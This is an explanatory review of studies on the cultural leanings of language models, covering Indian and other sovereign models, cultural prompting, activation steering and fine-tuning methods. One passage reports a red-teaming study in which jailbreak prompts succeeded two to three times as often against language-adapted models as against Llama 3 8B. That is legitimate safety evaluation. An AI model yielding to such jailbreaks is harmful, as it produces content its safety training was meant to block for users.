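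The first test used the ten WVS questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. No model landed in the same quadrant as India. Aryabhatta was close to India on religion and tradition but nearer to Western countries on self-expression, and Gajendra was the reverse. With no country named in the prompt, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States is. Sarvam-M was the closest of the six, and under some other prompts it was closer to India than the United States is. But Mistral 3.1, the French model it was adapted from, was even closer.

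For the second test, the researchers took 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indian and American opinion clearly differ. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so identical answers score 1, and then calculated which of the two publics a model resembled more:

alignment differential = similarity(model, India) − similarity(model, United States)

A negative result means that the model is closer to American opinion. The raw number is hard to interpret because Indians and Americans are further apart on some questions than on others. A model can't lean very far towards either side if the two sides nearly agree. Agarwal and colleagues therefore divided it by the largest lean possible on that question:

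normalised differential = alignment differential / (1 − similarity(India, United States))

A model that answered exactly as Indians do would score +1, one that answered exactly as Americans do would score −1, and one equally similar to both would score 0. Sarvam-M's average similarity was 0.44 to Indian opinion and 0.55 to American opinion, a difference of −0.11. Indian and American opinion had an average similarity of 0.48 to each other, so the largest possible difference was about 0.52. Dividing −0.11 by 0.52 gives −0.21. The published score is −0.22, a 22% tilt towards the United States, because the researchers divided separately for each question before averaging.

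Krutrim-2 and Nanda also tilted towards American opinion. The other three Indian models had tilts close to zero, and none of the models tilted significantly towards India.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indian respondents, 30% said "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, so its answer was further from Indian opinion than the American responses were.

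### What the differential leaves out

The differential shows which public a model resembles more, but not how close the model is to either. The Indian models look better in the study's similarity scores than in its conclusions. The table compares four of them with the models they were adapted from, and the last column gives their accuracy on CulturalBench's questions about India.

| Base model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Accuracy on India |
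|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.79 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.45 |

All four Indian models are closer to Indian opinion than their bases are. Aryabhatta, Airavata, Gajendra and Nanda (0.54) are also closer to it than American opinion is (0.48). So the finding that an American is the better stand-in holds for the value map but not for these 94 questions.

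This may not be much of an achievement, because the models also became more similar to American opinion, probably because their answers became less decided. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options will be moderately similar to almost any divided public. On the military rule question, where Indian opinion is split, such a model would match Indian opinion far better than American opinion without having learned anything about India. The similarity scores alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a real improvement.

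Vague answers are less likely to be right on questions of knowledge, and here the Indian models mostly did worse than the models they were built from. Sarvam-M's fall from 0.81 to 0.79 amounts to about one question, because the test has only 46 about India. The researchers report the fall as statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times, and repeating the same 46 questions doesn't test any more knowledge of India. Gajendra's fall from 0.57 to 0.45 is more convincing, because it amounts to five or six questions. GPT-4o had the highest score on India, at 0.85.

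The biggest loss was on NormAd's etiquette stories. When the prompt gave only the country, Mistral 3.1 judged 61% of the 29 Indian stories correctly and Sarvam-M 35%. In one story, Emily passes her friend the salt using only her left hand, which many Indians would find disrespectful. Only Mistral judged this one correctly. But Sarvam-M also did worse when the prompt stated the relevant rule, scoring 64% to Mistral's 78% on the Indian stories and 77% to 88% on the American ones. It seems to have become worse at applying rules in general, so forgotten Indian customs are probably only part of the problem.

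### Writing with an Indian model

Survey questions and quizzes may miss what people would notice in ordinary use. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked 115 people in India to write about their favorite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for time off. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, much as GPT-4o did. It did better on festivals, typically suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue.

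The finished texts differed very little between the two models. The researchers used a computer to measure how similar they were in meaning to texts by participants who wrote unaided, with 1 meaning the same. Texts written with Sarvam-M averaged 0.575 and those written with GPT-4o averaged 0.559. The difference favors the Indian model and is barely statistically significant. The analysis may overstate that significance, because each person wrote four texts and it did not allow for some people's writing being more typical than others'.

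### Exams and safety tests in six languages

India may be unusual because many of its models are small and recent. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The questions came from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources, so they test knowledge of a country's history and society, not its people's values. The table shows six models' scores on the exam closest to each model's home country, alongside the scores of two American models.

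| Model | Exam | Score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B (France) | French | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | Chinese | 85% | 82% | 46% |
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | Korean | 72% | 88% | 38% |
| Exaone3-7.8B (South Korea) | Korean | 45% | 88% | 38% |
| Typhoon (Thailand) | Thai | 46% | 73% | 47% |
| Nordic-Llama3 (Sweden) | Norwegian | 61% | 95% | 62% |

Only Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o on the exam from its own country. That result is a little doubtful, because the much smaller Qwen2-7B scored the same as the 72B model on the Chinese exam. The questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark that Alibaba also uses to evaluate its Qwen models, so familiarity with this kind of test may have helped.

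Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 are adapted from Llama 3, but neither did better than Llama 3 8B on their respective exams. The comparison is slightly unfair to Nordic-Llama3 because its Swedish developers were targeting the Nordic languages as a group, and the exam was only in Norwegian.

Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' answers to questions about local customs, without knowing which model had written them. In Norwegian, GPT-4o scored 5.0 out of 5 for how well its answers fitted local norms, and Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8. In Korean, GPT-4o scored 4.8 and HyperClovaX 4.3. HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o, 4.7 to 4.3, at continuing a passage from a Korean novel. Small differences like the Korean ones could easily be chance, because there were so few raters for six languages.

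The safety results are more worrying. Chae and colleagues combined ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time against Llama 3 8B, and two to three times as often against Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3. Adapting a model to a new language can evidently weaken the original developer's safety training, so a government that adapts one cheaply may have to pay for safety training again. The study used a single attack tool, and the exact rates could change with another.

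### Adapted models and models built from scratch

People who favor local models can reply that these tests mostly show problems with one way of making them, which is to train an existing model such as Llama or Mistral further on Hindi or Thai. This costs much less than building a model from scratch, but the new model inherits whatever the original learned from mostly Western text. The additional training data may not be local either. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra were all trained to follow instructions using examples machine-translated from English.

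The Korean results give this reply some support. HyperClovaX, which its developer trained mainly on Korean text, averaged 68% across the six exams, compared with 76% for Mistral-123B, but scored 14 points higher on the Korean exam. Exaone had the best Korean score among the small models, although it led Qwen2-7B by only two points. The adapted models showed no such advantage on their local exams. These results concern knowledge, so they don't show whether a model built from scratch would also have more local values.

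Agarwal and colleagues answer that developers already promote the small models as culturally aware, so it is fair to test them on that. They add that these models are prototypes for much larger investments, and it would be better to find out whether they work before scaling them up. They also point to Krutrim-2, which leaned clearly towards the United States even though an Indian company "seems" to have pretrained it from scratch. But this is one model of uncertain origin, so it is weak evidence on its own.

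Shahid suggests a way to reconcile the conflicting results. In her view, a model's country of origin matters only if its training data are largely cut off from Western sources, and no model that works in English can meet that condition. This would explain why Falcon did poorly against GPT-4, but Falcon's smaller size would also explain it.

Newer tests include more models built from scratch. Wedgwood and colleagues compared Jais-2 from the United Arab Emirates, Russia's YandexGPT-5-Lite and India's Airavata with four global models, and found that the local models did not dominate in their home regions. However, they scored each model on how far naming a country moved its answers towards that country's survey results. A local model whose answers were already close to those results would have little room to move and would score badly, so the measure is a poor test of whether the local models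 matched their home regions better.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. They collected value questionnaires and written judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and compared them with answers from various models, including some built for the region. Telling the models whose part to play brought their answers closer to the people's, even for the regional models. That is a bad sign, since a model whose normal answers were already local should not need the instruction. Even with the instruction, every kind of model remained much further from the full group than a few randomly chosen members of the group did.

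For factual knowledge, the user's language may matter more than the model's origin. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) covers about 80 models, both built from scratch and adapted. Nearly all of them have better access to local cultural knowledge in the local language, but their generally greater proficiency in English hides this. The advantage is therefore not specific to models built locally.

This evidence doesn't show what a large, well-funded local model could do. When Agarwal and colleagues ran their tests, India had no model as large as the leading ones. Param2 and Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model are much closer to what supporters of building locally have in mind. Running the same four tests on them would be an easy way to check them.

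### Using several models at once

A service could use several models and a router, a program that sends each request to whichever model suits it best. The exam scores from Chae and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the gain. A router that always chose the best of the ten models for each language would use a Qwen2 model for Chinese and GPT-4o for every other language. The average score would rise from 89.2% with GPT-4o alone to 89.8%.

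The gain is larger for a government that wants to avoid American providers. Without GPT-4o and Llama, the best single model is Qwen2-72B, with an unweighted average of 78.1% over the six exams. Choosing the best remaining model for each language would raise that to 82.7%, with more than half of the improvement coming from sending Korean questions to HyperClovaX. A local model can be useful for its own language even if it is mediocre at everything else.

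Values are a harder case, because a router can only choose among the answers its models give. In Zhang and colleagues' study of everyday requests, most people matched none of the models, so even a perfect router could not have found a match for them. Averaging the models' answers would be no better, because when answers lean the same way, their average does too.

Several models, or several copies of one model, can also work on an answer together. Yao and colleagues list such multi-agent systems among the existing methods for adapting models to a culture. But if copies of one model are meant to represent different cultures, each must still be able to answer from a point of view other than its default.

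A router also needs information about the user. Language is the easiest clue, but routing by language would send a Nigerian's question in English to the same model as an American's. The service would also need the user's country, which it could simply put in the prompt instead.

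## Changing the prompt instead of the model

Naming a country in the prompt is free and takes one sentence, and a user who dislikes the result can delete the sentence. The method also works with models whose weights are not public. Tao and colleagues, who call it cultural prompting, note that it suits people who have to write in English at work but would rather not express American values.

The method relies on the model having already learned about the culture. Sahu and colleagues doubt that models have learned enough, but for simple facts there is good evidence that they have learned more than their usual answers show.

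### Facts that a plain question does not bring out

GPT-4o answers orange when someone asks it in Japanese what color pumpkins are, but if the question is about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, which is right for most Japanese pumpkins. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, looked for similar gaps in seven models. Each question, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here", had one American answer and one local answer.

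One version of the question was in the local language and named no country. The other was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey." Most of the models chose the local answer at least ten percentage points more often with the second version. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, chose the Turkish answer 56% of the time without the country, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 91% of the time with it.

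Part of this gap may come from the questions. Nobody can say which name is common "here" without knowing the country. When the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities. Naming the United States in the prompt also raised Gemma's score on American questions from 60% to 90%, which an American default can't explain. Still, a model that picks the right answer nine times out of ten once it has the country must have already learned the facts.

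### Naming a country on the values map

In Tao and colleagues' map test, telling the three newest OpenAI models tested to answer as a person from a given country moved their answers closer to that country's values in 71 to 81% of cases. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

Results for individual countries varied widely around the average. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, which is close to a perfect match. But the instruction moved GPT-4o away from Finland and Switzerland, which it had already matched closely. Its distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. A service that added the country to every prompt would therefore make the match worse for Finnish users. The match also worsened for Taiwan, which was not close to GPT-4o's default to begin with, as the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

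*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* reports that the gains from prompting depend strongly on how the prompt is phrased, and that some countries stayed difficult for some models even after software rewrote the prompts to improve the match.

### Four ways of mentioning a country

In a prompt, users can say they live in a country, ask the model to answer as someone from that country, or ask it to predict how people there would answer. Wedgwood and colleagues compared these framings on newer models, using their 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions and 13 language-country pairs, such as Hindi and India or Spanish and Mexico. They also tested prompts in the local language that named no country.

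Their measure of success is how much closer the new prompt brings the model to people's answers:

movement = distance(model's default, people) − distance(model's new answer, people)

The default is the model's answer in English with no country named. A positive result means the prompt helped. A large change in the model's answers can still score zero or less if it goes in the wrong direction.

| Framing | Words added (English version) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
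|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | None | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User's country | "I am from Kenya." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Persona | "Answer as if you are from Kenya." | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Prediction | "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three mentions of a country. Even the best gain was modest, with the prompt reducing the distance between Gemini's answers and people's from 0.366 to 0.291, or by about a fifth. The reduction was also about a fifth for GPT-5.4, but only 6% for Claude. Gemini's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

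The remaining gap of 0.291 probably makes the models look worse than they are. The study's 21,008 answers amount to one for each combination of model, question, framing and language-country pair, and a single answer can't match the range of answers from a public whose members disagree. Some of the gap would therefore remain with any prompt that produces one answer.

A more serious problem is that prediction is a different task from giving advice. Someone deciding whether to accept an arranged marriage hasn't asked what the average Indian would say in a survey. The framing closest to ordinary conversation, "I am from India", had much less effect. It isn't obvious that it should have more, since the user has stated a fact about themselves and not asked the model to change its opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this. In Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a similar sentence did make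 the advice more collectivist, so stating one's background may affect advice more than survey answers.

The gains were largest for countries far from the models' defaults. Jordan gained most from prediction in three of the four models. Britain, Canada and the United States gained little. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.010 to 0.025 on these three countries, and Qwen's answers moved away from all three. As with Finland on the map, the models capture large differences from their defaults better than small ones.

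Results also varied by topic. All four models improved most clearly on religion but did poorly on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how trusting Indians are and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. A model that correctly rates Jordanians as more religious than Britons may still be inaccurate about how either public sees its courts or elections.

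### Differences between societies that models understate

Models also make societies look too similar when prompted to predict how people in them would respond. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted how people in 90 named societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios that more than 25,000 people had rated. Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviors, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations.

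The predicted differences between societies were on average less than half as large as the real ones. The models also predicted poorly which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The models' predictions were much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more explicitly about norms that involve vulgarity.

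These results are evidence against the view that naming the culture is enough. They don't refute it, because the models could have the knowledge and be bad at turning it into numbers. But the models didn't compress their ratings in general, since within a single society their ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did.

### Writing in the local language

A user who writes in their own language may not need to name a country if the language itself brings out the culture. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes an experiment that supports this idea. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang asked OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in English and Chinese. The questions covered loyalty to a group and whether a person's behavior came from their character or their situation. Both models' answers put more weight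 on the group and on context in Chinese, and more on the individual and on abstract logic in English.

The researchers also asked GPT for advice on two insurance slogans. It leaned towards "Your future, your peace of mind" when asked in English and "Your family's future, your promise" when asked in Chinese. Telling a model in English to take the role of a Chinese person shifted its answers in the same direction as prompting it in Chinese.

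Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding because the experiment covered only two models and used 4 to 12 items per task. They wrote larger sets of 30 to 60 items for their four main experiments and tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. A few models were sensitive to language on particular tasks, but language had no consistent effect.

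This is a reasonable warning against treating the original result as a general rule, but it doesn't refute that result. Sun and Wang did not have the original items, so they wrote their own, and they made the models give reasons for their ratings. In one experiment they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have removed the difference they were looking for.

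The language of a prompt can change some of the advice a model gives. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports how likely ChatGPT-4o was to recommend that a friend with signs of depression see a therapist. The average rating was 81 when the key message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese. Whether the friend lived in China or the United States had no significant effect. In Wedgwood and colleagues' survey questions, by contrast, naming the country mattered more than the language.

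For everyday norms, prompting in the local language reduced the models' errors slightly. It also made societies look more different from one another, but in two of the four models the added differences were no more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a useful test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the real difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

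Local facts are a more promising case, since a model's weak command of the local language often hides facts it has learned. *The Masked Advantage* suggests improving that command, but this takes more training, which a prompt can't provide.

### Stereotypes

Naming a country in the prompt can also produce a caricature. When Luther and Brown told eight models to answer Hofstede's survey as Japanese people, the models rated keeping time free for fun as unimportant, which pushed their indulgence scores below Japan's real score. Prompts naming India and China produced the answers with the most national pride, which again moved the results away from the survey data.

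Veselovsky and colleagues looked for the same problem in fiction. They had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a sentence giving the country. Naming the country made the stories more alike in all five models they compared, although for GPT-4o the change was within the margin of error. A language model that compared the stories also rated the ones with a named country as more stereotypical. The researchers did not ask readers from those countries, who might have judged differently.

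A user may therefore get an answer that is closer to the national average and less useful. For example, someone from Osaka who wants help with a short story probably doesn't want every draft to include cherry blossom.

### Adding a direction to the model's internal state

Activation steering avoids some of these problems by changing the model's internal state while it answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a secular and a traditional choice in the same situation. The average difference between the pairs gives a direction, which they then add to the activations when the model answers a new question:

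direction = average of (activations for secular choice − activations for traditional choice)

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. The model's weights stay the same.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, applied the method to the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Models often refuse direct questions about values or pick a neutral answer, so the researchers turned the ten map questions into 600 dilemmas with two options. One dilemma, based on the question about the importance of religion, describes a company that is considering swapping religious holidays for elective ones. The model has to support or oppose the plan, and the researchers measured the probability it gave each option. They used half the dilemmas to find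 the directions and half for testing.

The table shows how far three small models were from India's position on the map. The detailed profile describes an Indian man called Aarav and gives his views on God, abortion, authority and the other survey topics.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 3.66 | 2.45 | 3.59 |
| Country named | 3.59 | 2.58 | 3.48 |
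| Detailed profile | 2.55 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| Detailed profile and steering | 0.75 | 1.86 | 0.63 |

Across India, Denmark, Mexico and Vietnam, simply naming the country led to a statistically significant improvement in only one of 12 combinations of model and country. Steering combined with the profile helped in nearly all of them, though Llama changed much less than the other two models.

The low distances in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the researchers built each profile from the country's average answers to the same ten survey questions and chose the α that brought the model closest to the country's position. The direction contains nothing about India. The experiment shows that someone who already knows India's position on the map can push a small model towards it, but it doesn't show that this draws out what the model knows about Indians.

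The profiles also seem to contain a mistake. The Mexican describes himself as "Not at all happy" and the Dane as "Not very happy", although people in both countries usually report high levels of happiness in surveys. The researchers probably read the answer scale backwards.

Steering also has side effects. When Dang and colleagues used steering alone to move a model along one axis, the model moved 72 to 81% as far along the other. The two axes are also correlated among real countries, so this may partly reflect how values go together. But the linked movement makes it hard to give a model more traditional views on religion without also changing its views on other subjects, such as homosexuality. On a general knowledge test, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61% to 53% with one combination of profile and steering, while Llama's and Qwen's fell by two to three points.

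Veselovsky and colleagues' steering experiment is better evidence that the knowledge is already in the model. They averaged the steering directions for several countries, left out the country they were testing, and added the result to Gemma 2 9B. The share of Turkish answers rose from 56% to 68%. The direction contained nothing about Turkey, so the knowledge behind those answers must have come from the model. The researchers found a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures, which is evidence against the direction meaning only "not American".

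Naming the country was still far more effective on these questions, at 91%, but steering may do better for open-ended writing. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared steered text from Gemma 2 9B with text from a prompt that began "I am from" and the country's name. Two language models judged which was more faithful to the culture. Steering won 48% of the comparisons and lost 24%, and using both methods together did better still. For Egypt and Israel, steering helped only when the prompt also named the country.

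Unlike prompting, steering requires access to the model's internals. Anyone with some technical skill can try it on Gemma or Llama, but only their developers can try it on Claude or GPT.

### The default that remains

Cultural prompting helps only the users who think of it. The person asking about an arranged marriage may not realize that the model has a cultural lean, and most people probably mention their country only when they want something local. Giving a model other information about a person doesn't have the same effect. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the map questions as people in 234 occupations. The answers varied by occupation but mostly stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map.

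Luther and Brown favor putting the country in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. Users then don't have to ask for it themselves. But the developer decides which culture a user belongs to, and a woman in Lagos who wants to keep her job after marriage may not want advice fitted to the average Nigerian.

A model can also keep its default culture when the prompt names another country. When Khanuja and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B creative writing tasks that named no country, its internal activations were closest to those for the United States in 33% of cases and to those for the United Kingdom in 27%. When they named each of 22 countries in turn, the United States was still the closest match in 20% of cases and the United Kingdom in 16%, compared with about 4.5% each under an even split.

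## Changing how models are fine-tuned

Adding a sentence about the user's country to the prompt works only while that sentence stays there. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and many researchers think it also creates the default outlook. Prompting with a country's name shows that a model has often learned more about a culture than its usual answers suggest. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that models have learned about a range of values, but that their default behavior matches only some of them. If developers created that default with example answers and preferences, different examples and preferences should change it.

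A model has one cultural default but users in many countries, so anyone changing the default has to decide what the new one should be. Most researchers avoid this choice. They either train a separate version of the model for each culture, or still specify the culture in the prompt and train the model to respond to it better.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which is expensive. Most of the cultural experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

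new weights = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 16, then B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Training adjusts the 131,072 numbers in A and B and leaves the 16.8 million in W unchanged. The constant α scales the product BA, which is added to W. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as it did before until training begins.

Developers can add such pairs to many matrices at once. Yao and colleagues adapt seven in each layer of the model. The added numbers, called an adapter, fit in a small file, so a service could keep one copy of the model and a different adapter for each culture. Finding good examples is much harder than training an adapter, which can take very little data and computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele needed fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

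### Training on survey answers

An early approach took fine-tuning examples from the World Values Survey (WVS). *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) started with only 50 WVS questions and paired each with the answer typical of a culture. For the statement that men make better political leaders than women, the typical answer was "disagree" for English-speaking cultures and "strongly agree" for Arabic ones.

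Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so the researchers had GPT-4 reword the questions. They discarded any rewording whose meaning, as measured by another language model, was too far from the original. Then they replaced some words in the remaining rewordings with synonyms and filtered the results again. Five templates per question and two sentences per template gave 500 new examples. Because the answers stay the same, the new examples vary the wording without adding information about the culture.

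The filter was not very strict. One of the 50 statements was "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud". The researchers present one rewording of it as a success, even though it changes the goal to "to bring vanity to my parents".

Li and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train nine versions of GPT-3.5, one per culture, at about $6 each. They also trained a single version for all nine, with a sentence in the prompt specifying the culture. On average, the separate versions beat ordinary GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5%. But the tests mostly measured how well the models spotted offensive language, hate speech and spam in different languages, so they don't show whether the new models' values were closer to those of Arabs or Koreans.

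Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, repeated the approach with newer models and found another explanation for the gains. They trained a LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures and tested it on offensive language. Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100 for the base version but fell from 30.0 to 28.0 for the instruction-tuned version. Both versions gave fewer unusable answers after training. The survey examples had at least taught them to pick one of the options, which is useful but has little to do with culture.

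If the training had taught culture, the Korean adapter should be the best one for Korean texts. To check this, the researchers divided each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score that any adapter achieved there, then averaged the results:

distinctiveness = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter / best score of any adapter)

The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76, meaning a culture's own adapter typically did about a quarter worse than the best one, which was often an adapter for another culture. Adding etiquette stories from NormAd to the survey data raised Llama's score to 0.89. It also raised Gemma 2's from 0.81 to 0.83 and Qwen 2.5's from 0.92 to 0.94.

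High scores on this measure are hard to interpret because ten identical adapters would tie for best everywhere and score a perfect 1. Qwen's 0.94 could mean that its adapters learned their cultures well or that they hardly differ. Llama's low score is more informative because it shows that matching the adapter to the culture often didn't matter.

Another weakness of this kind of data is that it gives one answer per culture. For Arabic, Li and colleagues averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq, so the training data left out disagreement among Jordanians. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which uses separate parts of the WVS for training and testing, reports a trade-off between matching a culture and preserving diversity.

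### Training on the model's own answers

Survey data are scarce for many countries, but a model that has already learned about a culture can generate its own training examples. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) tries this with Llama 3 8B, using a method called CultureSPA.

The model first wrote about 13,000 survey-style questions, using 260 from the World Values Survey as a guide. It answered each question 19 times, once with no country named and once as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept the country-specific answers that differed from the answer with no country named, assuming these were the most informative about a culture. That left 62,127 examples, or about 27% of the country-specific answers.

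CultureSPA then trained the model on the examples with LoRA. Because the training prompts still named the country, the model learns to adjust its answers more when someone mentions a country, but its default answers don't change.

The gains were small. On a 100-point scale of agreement with each country's most common World Values Survey answers, the average score rose from 66.2 to 67.3. It reached 68.0 in a variant where the model compared the country with other cultures while writing its examples. In this variant, Nigeria's score rose by about five points, but Germany's fell by half a point.

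A better prompt did about as well as the basic version of the method. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 67.5 when told to think about how the country relates to other cultures. Training on top of that prompt added less than 0.3 points, as one would expect if training and prompting draw on the same knowledge. This also means that the method can't correct the model's errors. A model that portrays every Japanese person as deferential will do the same in the training examples it writes.

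A later paper, *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025), generates training data grounded in social norms to give the examples more substance. But its World Values Survey test still puts a respondent's profile in the prompt, so it too measures how well the model role-plays that respondent.

### Soft prompts

Soft prompt tuning is a compromise between writing a prompt and changing the weights. A model turns each piece of text it reads, called a token, into a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of such lists that don't correspond to words. Training adjusts these numbers, and the service inserts them before the user's text. For Llama 3.1 8B, ten of these artificial tokens contain 40,960 numbers.

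Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, searched for soft prompts that would make four small models answer Hofstede's survey like people in Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. Ordinary training relies on calculating how a small change in each number in the soft prompt would affect the result. Hofstede's survey gives only six scores at the end, so the researchers used a method modeled on evolution. They started with seven soft prompts, ran the whole survey with each, mixed and altered them, and favored those that came closest to the country's real scores. They repeated this for up to 50 rounds.

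The search brought the models closer to the target in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. With Llama 3.1 8B and the United States, the average error per dimension fell from 21.9 points to 2.9. However, the error was measured on the same questions the search was optimizing, so a low error mainly shows that the search worked.

The WVS is a fairer test because the search did not use it. On the WVS, ordinary prompts with a few handwritten examples of the culture had a lower error than the soft prompts in 9 of 16 cases, including all four for Saudi Arabia. A soft prompt may still be convenient for a service that has no good examples. But the service needs access to the model's internals, and nobody can read a soft prompt to check how it represents Saudis.

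### Direct preference optimization

Many people who aren't good at writing model answers still know which answer they like, and preference tuning needs only that choice. The most common method in the cultural studies is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example consists of a request, a chosen response and a rejected one. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(chosen) / P₀(chosen) ) − log( P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) ) ] )

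P is the probability the model now gives to a response, and P₀ is the probability a frozen copy from before training gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The loss falls when the chosen response has gained more probability than the rejected one since training began.

At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. Setting β too low can ruin the model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs with β at 0.05, Llama counted "1, 2, 3" or repeated itself, and they had to raise β to 0.2.

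The loss depends only on how the two responses differ. If both tell the user to follow their heart and the chosen response is warmer in tone, the model learns to be warmer.

### Japanese judgments and the Japanese language

Companies often tune models for other languages with preference data translated from English. Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, tested whether this also passes on English speakers' values. He used two sets of short sentences that people had judged morally wrong or acceptable, one from people in Japan and the other from people in the United States, Canada and Britain. He machine-translated each set into the other language, which gave him four sets and let him separate the effect of the language from the effect of whose judgments they were.

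Jinnai trained three Japanese models on 14,000 examples from each set, using DPO with LoRA. The correct judgment served as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. The table shows how often each model then agreed with new judgments from Japan.

| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 56% | 43% | 57% |
| Japanese judgments, in Japanese | 78% | 76% | 78% |
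| Japanese judgments, in English | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| English speakers' judgments, in Japanese | 49% | 63% | 76% |
| English speakers' judgments, in English | 53% | 67% | 71% |

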